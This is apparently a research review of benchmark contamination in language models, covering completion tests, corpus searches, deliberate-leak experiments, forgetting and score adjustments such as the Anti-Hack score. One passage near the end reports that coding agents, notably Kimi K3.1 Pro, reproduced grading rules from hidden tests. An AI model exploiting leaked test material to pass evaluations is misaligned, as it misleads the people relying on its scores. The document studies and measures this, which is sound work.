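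Running the code takes two to five minutes per function, so Meeus et al. also tested language models as faster judges. The best judge found 68% of the functionally equivalent cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Only about 2% of the functions in that test were equivalent, so roughly four in ten of its flags would be false. A developer could use it to choose which functions to run, but not to measure the rate.

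## Testing for leaked benchmark questions by completion

Because a public benchmark's questions are published, anyone can give a model the first part of one and check whether it writes the rest. This is partial-prompt completion, a common test for benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. The procedure resembles that of Carlini and colleagues, but they started with passages they knew were in the training data and measured how many the models could reproduce. A contamination tester usually knows nothing about the training data and treats a successful reproduction as evidence that the question was in it.

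That inference is safest when the match is long, but benchmark questions are short. Testers therefore use a fraction of each question as the prefix, such as the first 60%, instead of a fixed 50 tokens. Anand (2026) found in *How Much Is Left Matters* that a 60% prefix leaves a median of only 11 words in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. That is about 22 tokens at the ICLR paper's average of 25 words per 50 tokens.

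### Naming the dataset in the prompt

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI has not published. They gave the models the first part of a dataset item, with its label if it had one, under two instructions. The guided instruction named the dataset and the split the item came from, and asked for the exact continuation. The general instruction asked only for a suitable continuation.

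One item came from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The first text describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote the dataset's second sentence, "The cat waited at the top." With the general instruction, GPT-4 expressed a similar idea in different words.

Golchin and Surdeanu used ten items to judge each part of a dataset, and tried two decision rules:

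- The part is contaminated if completions under the guided instruction overlap significantly more with the true text than completions under the general one.
- The part is contaminated if GPT-4, acting as a judge, finds at least one exact match or two near-exact matches among the guided completions.

The second rule worked better. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 92% to 100% of cases across seven datasets, and it gave evidence that GPT-4 had trained on test items from WNLI and two other datasets. But the experts did not have OpenAI's training data either, so the match shows that GPT-4 can recognise a copy about as well as a person can, and is little evidence of whether the copy came from memory.

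Naming the dataset in the prompt can improve the result without contamination, because the name also indicates what format to use. The argument behind the first rule, that only contamination can explain the improvement, is therefore too strong. WNLI's second sentences typically repeat part of the first text with a noun in place of the pronoun, so a model that had learned only this convention could have written the sentence about the cat.

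Golchin and Surdeanu also tested their method by training GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets in which they had found no contamination. The method then found at least one exact copy from each dataset. This confirms that the method can detect leaked items, but not that it rarely gives false alarms.

### Comparing each question with a paraphrase

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared original questions with rewritten ones in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, to allow for text a model can predict without having seen it in training. They tested 31 open models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. For each problem, they joined the question and its worked answer, picked five starting points in the combined text, and checked whether the model predicted the next few tokens exactly under greedy decoding. The share of correct predictions is the n-gram accuracy,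 where an n-gram is a run of n tokens.

ChatGPT then produced three paraphrased versions of each benchmark, and Xu and colleagues calculated how far accuracy fell:

relative drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on paraphrases) / accuracy on originals

In one of their examples, a model predicted 38.47% of five-token runs correctly in the original training problems and 21.52% in ChatGPT's paraphrases of them, a relative drop of 44%. Some of the drop could be due to ChatGPT's style, so they subtracted the relative drop for the benchmark's test problems, which ChatGPT had paraphrased in the same way. A large difference suggests that the model had trained on the training problems more than on the test problems.

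By this measure, about half of the models may have used the training problems. Using them is legitimate if the developer discloses it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Leaked test problems are more serious, but this comparison detects them poorly because the difference is near zero whether a model trained on both sets or neither.

Xu and colleagues therefore also looked for individual problems in which a model got all five predictions right. Alibaba's Qwen-1.8B did so for 223 GSM8K training problems, 67 MATH training problems and 25 MATH test problems. These results suggest that the model had seen those problems, but they don't prove it, because each prediction covers only five tokens and a competent model can often continue a line of arithmetic without having memorised it.

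### Qwen2.5 and the missing 40%

Problems written after a model's release are a cleaner control than paraphrases, if they are similar in kind. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B on older and newer maths benchmarks. They prompted the models with the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem, using greedy decoding and no chat formatting. The table shows how often the output matched the rest of the problem exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths.

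| Benchmark (problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AMC (83) | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
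| Minerva Math (272) | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (100) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The version of LiveMathBench used in the test dates from May 2025, after Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama were released, so it serves as a control. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the problems in MATH-500 but none in LiveMathBench. Llama completed 3.8% of those in MATH-500 and none in LiveMathBench.

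Wu and colleagues also checked whether the output correctly answered the original problem. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2% and 1%. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general Qwen2.5-7B model supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, word for word and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama wrote a different question about divisors. A right answer can occasionally be a coincidence, as when Llama solved one AIME 2025 problem by faulty reasoning, but coincidence can't explain correct answers to half of a benchmark.

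Together, these results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trained on many MATH-500 problems. They do not show that the model recalled every correct answer, since a model can memorise a question and still have to solve it.

### Why this mattered for random rewards

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. In 2025 some researchers reported that Qwen2.5 models also improved when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, while Llama models gained little or nothing.

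If random rewards can raise a score, a higher score after training doesn't show that the model learned anything from the rewards. This cast doubt on the many papers that had tested new training methods on Qwen2.5 with MATH-500 and similar benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect and considered two explanations. Random rewards might have helped the model retrieve memorised answers, or Qwen2.5 might be so good at maths that almost any further training helps. If the second is right, random rewards should also help on problems that weren't in its training data.

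To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems and called the result RandomCalculation. The program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps. Wu and colleagues trained on 700 problems with 5 steps, and separately on 700 with 10, keeping 300 of each for validation. The answers often have many decimal places, so a strict right-or-wrong reward would rarely be positive. They instead gave partial credit for an answer a when the true value was b:

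reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

A tiny constant in the last denominator prevents division by zero. If the true value is 8 and the model answers 8.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.025 = 0.775.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems grew from 5 to 10 steps. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

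Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out mathematical skill as the explanation. The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen2.5 on every task, but RandomCalculation is not just newer than MATH-500. It also contains only arithmetic, has long decimals as answers, and uses a different reward. New word problems of the same type and difficulty as those in MATH-500 would have been a better control.

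A simpler cause, the prompt format, also explains part of the gain on MATH-500. The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse with the official chat format than with the plain question. During training with random rewards, its score mostly rose to the level it could already reach without the chat format.

Wu and colleagues also propose a way that random rewards could strengthen recall. The training method, GRPO, limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one update, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. With random rewards, training tends to push a probability down if it rises above this range and up if it falls below. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards would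 therefore reinforce tokens that already have a very high probability, which occur both in memorised solutions and in steps the model is simply good at.

Contamination therefore plausibly explains part of the random-reward results, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. Either way, new training methods should be tested, as the paper advises, on uncontaminated problems and, where possible, on more than one family of models.

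### The fewer words left, the more matches

The completion test can give false positives. On LiveMathBench, with 80% of each problem as the prompt, both models completed 5% of the problems exactly, although neither could have trained on them. Anand measured how often such false positives occur in seven open models, using MATH-500 and 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. All seven models are older than the 2026 competition, but three of them may have trained on the 2025 problems.

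The audit scored each output by exact match and by ROUGE-L. Exact match required the output to begin with the true remainder, apart from trivial differences in formatting. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, not necessarily side by side, and converts its length into a score from 0 to 1. The audit flagged outputs that scored at least 0.75. If the output and the remainder are both eight words long, six shared words in the same order are enough to reach that score.

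The table groups MATH-500 problems by the number of words left to complete after a 60% prefix, and shows the share of each group that ROUGE-L flagged. The R1-Distill models are versions of Qwen2.5-Math that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1.

| Model | 8 words or fewer (178 problems) | 9 to 14 (162) | 15 to 24 (105) | 25 or more (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
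| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.6% | 6.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 0% |

For every model, the flag rate fell steeply as the remainder grew longer. When the remainder was 25 words or more, at least the average suffix length in the ICLR paper, only the Qwen2.5 models had any flagged problems, three for the larger model and two for the smaller. Minerva Math, an older benchmark, leaves a median of 22 words after a 60% prefix, so its low completion rates may be partly due to longer remainders and do not show that its problems never leaked.

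The fall alone does not prove that the extra flags are false, because a short remainder is also easier to recall. The AIME problems provide better evidence. No model completed any of them exactly from prefixes of 40% or 60%, but at 80%, 8.6% of outputs were exact matches, or 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone. ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% of outputs at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. AIME problems typically end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after an 80% prefix.

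The zero at the 60% prefix comes from seven models tested on the same 60 problems, so the true rate for any one model could still be about 5%. MATH-500 may also produce more false positives at the same prefix percentage, because its problems tend to be shorter than AIME problems and leave fewer words to complete. But even a rate of 5% could explain only a small part of the 54.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

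### Comparing models on the same problem

Short remainders might be easy to guess because maths problems share stock phrases, such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", which occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2. Anand predicted that shared style would explain at least 30% of the flags. The audit compared each output with the endings of other problems of similar length. If a model had only picked up the general style, its output should resemble those endings almost as closely as the true one. Shared style explained only 21% of the 384 flags.

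Most of the predictability must therefore come from the individual problem. For example, once a problem has defined a quantity, its last few words are often just a request for that quantity. New problems can't fully control for this, because some problems are more predictable than others.

Anand counted a flag as specific to a model if the model's ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75 and the median score of models from other families on the same problem was below 0.5. Counting only these flags, with a 60% prefix, lowered the flag rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4% and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 14.6% to 5.8%. The rates for the other five models fell from 5.8–9.8% to 0.6–1.6%.

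The specific rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also stayed nearly constant, at 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0% with prefixes of 40%, 60% and 80%, while its raw rate rose from 13.0% to 35.8%. Prediction gets easier as the prefix grows, so the steadier specific rate is more likely to reflect recall.

This calibration probably misses some contamination, because it discards any problem that several families have memorised. The comparison group for Qwen2.5 also consisted mostly of its relatives (two models derived from Qwen2.5-Math and two from Qwen3). If they had trained on the same leaked problems, some real recall by Qwen2.5 would have looked like ordinary prediction. The 11.4% therefore shows that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalls problems that the others do not, but it is not an estimate of how much of MATH-500 was in the model's training data.

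### Leaked questions that a model does not complete

The test may miss contamination in the R1-Distill models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek built from it, completed only 2.6% and had a specific flag rate of 1.6%. The distilled model may have forgotten the problems, or it may still benefit from training on them even though it can't reproduce them. Anand treats the result as consistent with missed contamination, but not as proof of it.

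A search of training data also suggests that most of Olmo 3's flags came from prediction. Anand searched OLMo 2's training data for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough, and found matches for 183 of 346 problems. Olmo 3's developers removed benchmark matches from the later stages of training but not from the first, so the model may have processed some of these problems. Yet ROUGE-L did not flag the problems it was more likely to have seen at a higher rate. It flagged 1 of the 28 problems whose words appeared in a large collection of web text, and 16 of the 163 whose words appeared in neither that collection nor the OLMo 2 corpus. This evidence is limited because the numbers are small and Olmo 3's own corpus was not available to search in this way.

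Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models, so they knew which questions had leaked. They trained the models on half of the questions in each of six benchmarks, with step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, and tested whether ten detection methods could tell these questions from the other half. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unleaked one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

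Leaking the questions raised the average benchmark score of one model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 8.8 points. The completion test detected the leak with an AUROC of 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A method based on the average loss on the model's own answers reached 75.5%, but brief reinforcement learning on clean problems then cut this to 61.3%.

The completion test did no better on models that already had strong reasoning skills. When Wang and colleagues trained four such models only on leaked questions and solutions, the test scored between 50.3% and 56.6%. One model's average benchmark score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, while the test did no better than guessing.

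The reason may be that this kind of fine-tuning trains the model to produce a solution given its question, but not to write the question. For the contaminated Qwen2.5 model, the loss-based method scored 75.5% using the answers but 52.2% using the wording of the questions. Completion can find questions that a model learned to write, as in ordinary pretraining, but may miss questions that it learned only to answer.

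When given only part of a question, reasoning models also tend to start solving it instead of completing the text. Wang and colleagues had to use an 80% prefix to avoid this. Neither a short prefix nor an 80% prefix works well for these models, since a short one may produce no continuation to score and an 80% one gives the most false positives.

Some chat models will not continue the text at all. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) ran a completion test on *KMMMU*, a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images. For each question longer than 150 tokens, they gave three commercial models the image and the first 35% of the text, then used another model to judge how faithfully each output reproduced the rest of the question. They repeated the test with the exam's name and year as a hint. The table gives the range of results across four sources of questions, with and without the hint.

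| Model | Refused to continue | Invented a continuation | Average faithfulness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 95–100% | 0–3% | 0–0.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 79–100% | 0–17% | 0–2.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 16–50% | 36–77% | 6.5–18.6 |

The *KMMMU* paper finds no strong evidence of memorisation in these results, but acknowledges that they cannot rule out exposure to the questions. The results for GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-3-Pro are hardly evidence either way, because a model can refuse to reproduce text it has memorised. The result for Gemini-3-Flash is more informative, because that model usually attempted a continuation and got it wrong.

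### Settings that make a completion test more reliable

The lengths of the prefix and remainder matter most. Anand recommends prefixes of at most 60% of the problem and suggests remainders of at least 15 words. With a 60% prefix, only 160 MATH-500 problems have remainders that long. By the audit's figures, the flag rates on those problems are 12.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 0.6% to 3.1% for the other five models. This length filter therefore separates Qwen2.5 from the rest almost as well as comparing model families does. A 40% prefix would leave more problems with long enough remainders, but the models would recall fewer of them.

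Exact match is the safer score. A tester who wants to allow small differences in wording can use ROUGE-L, but the results need a baseline from unseen problems. Given the first 60% of each LiveMathBench problem, neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama completed any exactly, yet both had an average ROUGE-L score of about 0.32.

The unseen problems should match the benchmark in style and in the number of words left to complete, and the tester should report the false-positive rate on them next to the main result. Sixty problems are too few to measure a low rate for one model. Completions from other model families help identify problems with predictable endings, especially if the families come from different developers.

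It is also best to test the base model, without a chat format, if the developer has released it. Wu and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of MATH-500 from a 60% prefix, while Anand found 8.8% for the version trained to follow instructions. The gap is large, though the two studies may differ in small details of scoring. If only a chat model is available, the tester should count refusals and direct answers separately from failed completions, and check that the model will complete well-known text when asked in the same way.

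Even with these settings, the test is much better at finding contamination than at ruling it out. If a model produces long, exact completions for many benchmark questions but almost none for matched new problems, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the questions or close copies of them. A low rate is only weak evidence against contamination if the model is a distilled model, a reasoning model or a chat model that refuses. In those cases, a tester may need a method whose prompts contain no part of the target question.

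## How leaked test questions change scores

Even a perfect completion test would not show how much a leak raised a model's score. Four things need separating, because one does not guarantee the next:

- **Presence:** the question is in the training data.
- **Recall:** the model can write the question out word for word.
- **Reliance:** the model gets the question right only because it trained on it.
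- **Inflation:** the benchmark score is higher than the same model would have earned without the leak.

Suppose that 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are in the training data and the model can reproduce 100 of them. If it would have solved 70 of those 100 anyway and gained nothing from the other 200, the leak turned 30 wrong answers into right ones and raised the score by 3 percentage points. A model can also benefit from a leaked question it can't reproduce, since it may have memorized the answer but not the question's wording.

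### Searching a corpus for test questions

Presence is the easiest to check if the tester has the corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made 46 TB of text searchable, including the Pile, a filtered web collection called DCLM-baseline, and three web crawls from early 2025. A full suffix array would take up several times as much space as the text. Their index stores only every 32nd entry, plus a compressed and rearranged copy of the text from which a program can work out the missing entries. The whole index is 44% of the size of the original text.

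They cut each test question into 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and searched for all of them:

share found = strings that occur at least once in the corpus / strings in the question

A question counts as clean if the corpus contains less than 20% of its strings, dirty if it contains at least 80%, and suspicious in between. A question with 30 such strings is dirty if the corpus contains at least 24 of them. For benchmarks that test reading comprehension, the team searched for the passage instead. The table shows the share of dirty items.

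| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | Next 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
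| HumanEval (code) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

A language model sorted the test questions flagged as leaked by what else was on the page. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of them appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without any answer. About 1% were false alarms, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated dialogue. The search also misses copies that are paraphrased or differ only in capitalisation.

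A low rate in one corpus is weak evidence of a low rate in another. Few MATH-500 problems are dirty in DCLM-baseline, but Anand's looser search of OLMo 2's training data found matches for more than half of the problems tested, mostly in collections of mathematical writing.

### Adding test questions on purpose

To measure how leaked test questions change scores, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and inserted different groups of them into the training data 4, 12, 32 or 144 times, at random positions. The paper gives the third number as both 32 and 36. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and removed near-duplicates, so that training on one question would not give away another. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best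 use of a fixed amount of compute. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

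Leaked questions raise scores more when the model is larger or the questions are repeated more often, as with recall of ordinary text. Four copies added 6 points in the smallest model and about 16 in the two largest. But while verbatim recall rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of copies doubles, these scores do not. In the smallest model, each doubling added roughly 5 points between 4 and 12 copies, 17 between 12 and 32, and 7 after that, as accuracy approached its ceiling.

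Multiple choice is an easy test of memory because the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues found that models trained on 100 billion tokens answered questions from three benchmarks more accurately when training included a single copy of those questions. Accuracy improved little or not at all on questions from the same benchmarks that they had left out of the training text.

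A model that has to write out a solution seems to need many more copies of the test questions before its score rises. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, their scores under greedy decoding jumped to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

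The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the largest model's training data and 21% of the smallest model's. The same copies would be a much smaller share of trillions of tokens, so the threshold can't be applied to a model trained on that much data.

Loss was more sensitive than the score, and even one copy of the test set in the training data lowered the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one copy can give a model a lower loss than unlimited training on clean data would. However, they extrapolated the clean-data limit from five small models, and it corresponds to a perplexity of about 36, which is implausibly high for a large model on mathematical text.

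Random sampling weakens the advantage from leaked questions, especially on long solutions, because each extra token is another chance for an error. In the largest model with 316 copies, switching from greedy decoding to random sampling cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

### Forgetting

A leak early in training may have no visible effect by the end. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens. After another 12.5 billion tokens of clean data, the model was no more accurate on questions that had appeared 144 times than on questions that had never appeared.

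The advantage disappeared completely only when the clean data was new. When Bordt et al. trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained. Questions had the strongest lasting effect when they were spread evenly through training, whereas in Hubble, text inserted in the last quarter of training was remembered best. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers deliberately mixed test sets into its last 100 billion training tokens. The gain was smaller than they expected, and accuracy stayed well short of perfect, which is closer to Bordt's result.

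Forgetting also happens in larger models. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

One contributing mechanism is weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The share of an early update that survives to the end is at most

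(1 − r₁d) × (1 − r₂d) × … × (1 − rₙd)

where d is the decay setting and r is the learning rate at each later step. With d = 0.1 and a constant r of 0.0003, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this product shrank. Bordt and colleagues therefore use it to estimate that OLMo-7B has forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is a rough guide, since early data also influences the direction that later training takes.

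### Leaks that return after fine-tuning

A model that appears to have forgotten a benchmark may still benefit from the leak later. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 3 models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K test set and of MBPP, a set of programming problems, into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated versions scored higher at first, but the gap was close to zero by the end of this training.

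They then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no leaked test questions. The gap reopened to 2 to 4 points in nearly every case, whether they used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning with GRPO. So the "complete" forgetting that Bordt and colleagues observed may mean only that the knowledge no longer affects answers before fine-tuning.

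Gaps of this size are close to the noise. With 1,319 GSM8K questions and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two independent scores is almost 4 points. Separate training runs add further variation. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports that in the largest Hubble pair, the contaminated model scored 2.2 points lower than its clean counterpart on questions that neither had trained on. The main evidence for a returning leak is that the gaps are in the same direction across models and tasks.

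Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested questions that they had not leaked. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also had a smaller advantage on the unleaked ones, which Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret as real learning. That interpretation is uncertain for maths, because the comparison set, GSMPlus, consists of edited GSM8K problems, and memorising the original may help a model solve the edited version.

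Fine-tuning can also reduce the effect of a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems. This lowered the loss on the test set for models that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies of it, but raised the loss for models trained on more. The heavily contaminated models apparently lost memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve problems.

### Does rewording the questions remove the advantage?

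Schaeffer and colleagues tested contaminated models on reworded MATH problems and, separately, on MATH problems with changed numbers. The models' scores fell to nearly zero in both cases, so their high scores on the original problems had come entirely from recall. A developer might conclude that rewording a benchmark is enough to make it fair again.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found the opposite with questions that nobody could solve by reasoning. Each question was a database query or a short Python program with one value missing and four candidates for it. The correct value depended on a private record that linked a code in the question to one candidate. For each model and question type, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on the records for a different half of the questions. Singh could then test every question with one adapter that had trained on its record and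 one that had not.

Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B got about 25% right without the record, roughly what guessing would give, and scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher with it. The advantage was almost as large when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed the structure of the databases and programs.

This is the clearest demonstration of reliance, although the size of the effect does not carry over to ordinary benchmarks, where a model can work out many of the answers. The two studies probably got different results from rewording because their models had memorised different things. Schaeffer's small models had to reproduce a whole solution, which a reworded question no longer triggered. Singh's models only had to link a code to a value, and the rewording left the code unchanged. Rewording a benchmark can therefore expose memorised solutions but miss memorised links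 like these.

### Letting a model run on after its answer

These experiments show how leaks can change scores, but not which public models were trained on leaked questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues looked for leaks from 20 benchmarks in four base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and disabled the usual stopping rules so that the model kept writing after answering. Base models typically continue with more questions in the same format, and the team counted how many of these were other questions from the same test set.

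An output counted only if it contained the complete question, all its answer options and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. For programming problems, it had to contain the benchmark's own solution rather than another working program. The table gives the share of each test set that the models reproduced.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
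|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is stronger evidence than completing a partial prompt, because no part of the target is in the prompt. Given 60% of a maths problem, a model can sometimes guess the last few words. Here it has to supply the names, the numbers, the wrong options and the answer. ERNIE and MiMo reproduced a HumanEval problem with its original typo, "examble". In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions that ERNIE wrote were complete matches, in the order of the test set. That order can't be inferred from the content of the questions, since one about saving money for a holiday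 is followed by one about fog.

The test probably works because of the order of the questions. When a model trains on a file of test questions, each question is part of the prefix for the next, so the method resembles Carlini's prefix test with the preceding question as the cue.

Removing the target from the prompt does not rule out false matches when the test items are related. WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one twin in its prompt can write the other without having memorised it. That would explain why all four models have similar rates on WinoGrande, and Qin and colleagues warn against reading those matches as evidence of a leak.

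Coding agents also showed signs of leaked material. On 9 of 63 benchmark tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An AI judge made these counts, so they are less certain than counts of exact matches.

### What zero credit takes away

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's benchmark scores with every leaked question marked wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. The table gives averages over the 20 benchmarks.

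| Model | Original score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it assumes that a model would have failed every question it can recite, which is far too harsh for a capable model. Hy3 scored 88.7 on HumanEval while reciting few of the problems, yet ERNIE's score drops from 100 to 3.7, the maximum possible with 96.3% of the problems marked wrong. The adjustment also marks the WinoGrande matches wrong, despite the warning about them, and this accounts for over a third of the small drops for Hy3 and DeepSeek.

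ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not reproduce gives another estimate. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published scores and leak rates.

| Benchmark | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on questions not recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | About 97% of 73 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | About 86% of 260 |
| GPQA | 59.2 | 32.8 | About 50% of 293 |

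By this estimate, the leak added about 9 points on GPQA, 5 on GSM8K and 1 or 2 on OpenBookQA. The GPQA result is the most informative, because ERNIE got about 76% of the recited questions right and 50% of the rest, which is within the range of the other three models' overall scores (47.5 to 50.9). The estimates may be too low, since ERNIE may have memorised questions it never wrote out. They may also be wrong if the recited questions were easier or harder than the rest.

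Zero credit can also correct too little. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with stricter tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but matched the solution for only 6.1%, so it keeps 78.7 of its 84.8 points. If reciting the question is enough to lose credit, its HumanEval+ score falls to 1.2 and its average over all 20 benchmarks falls to 60.9. The Anti-Hack score is useful as a warning that a result depends heavily on leaked questions, but it doesn't estimate what the model would have scored without them.

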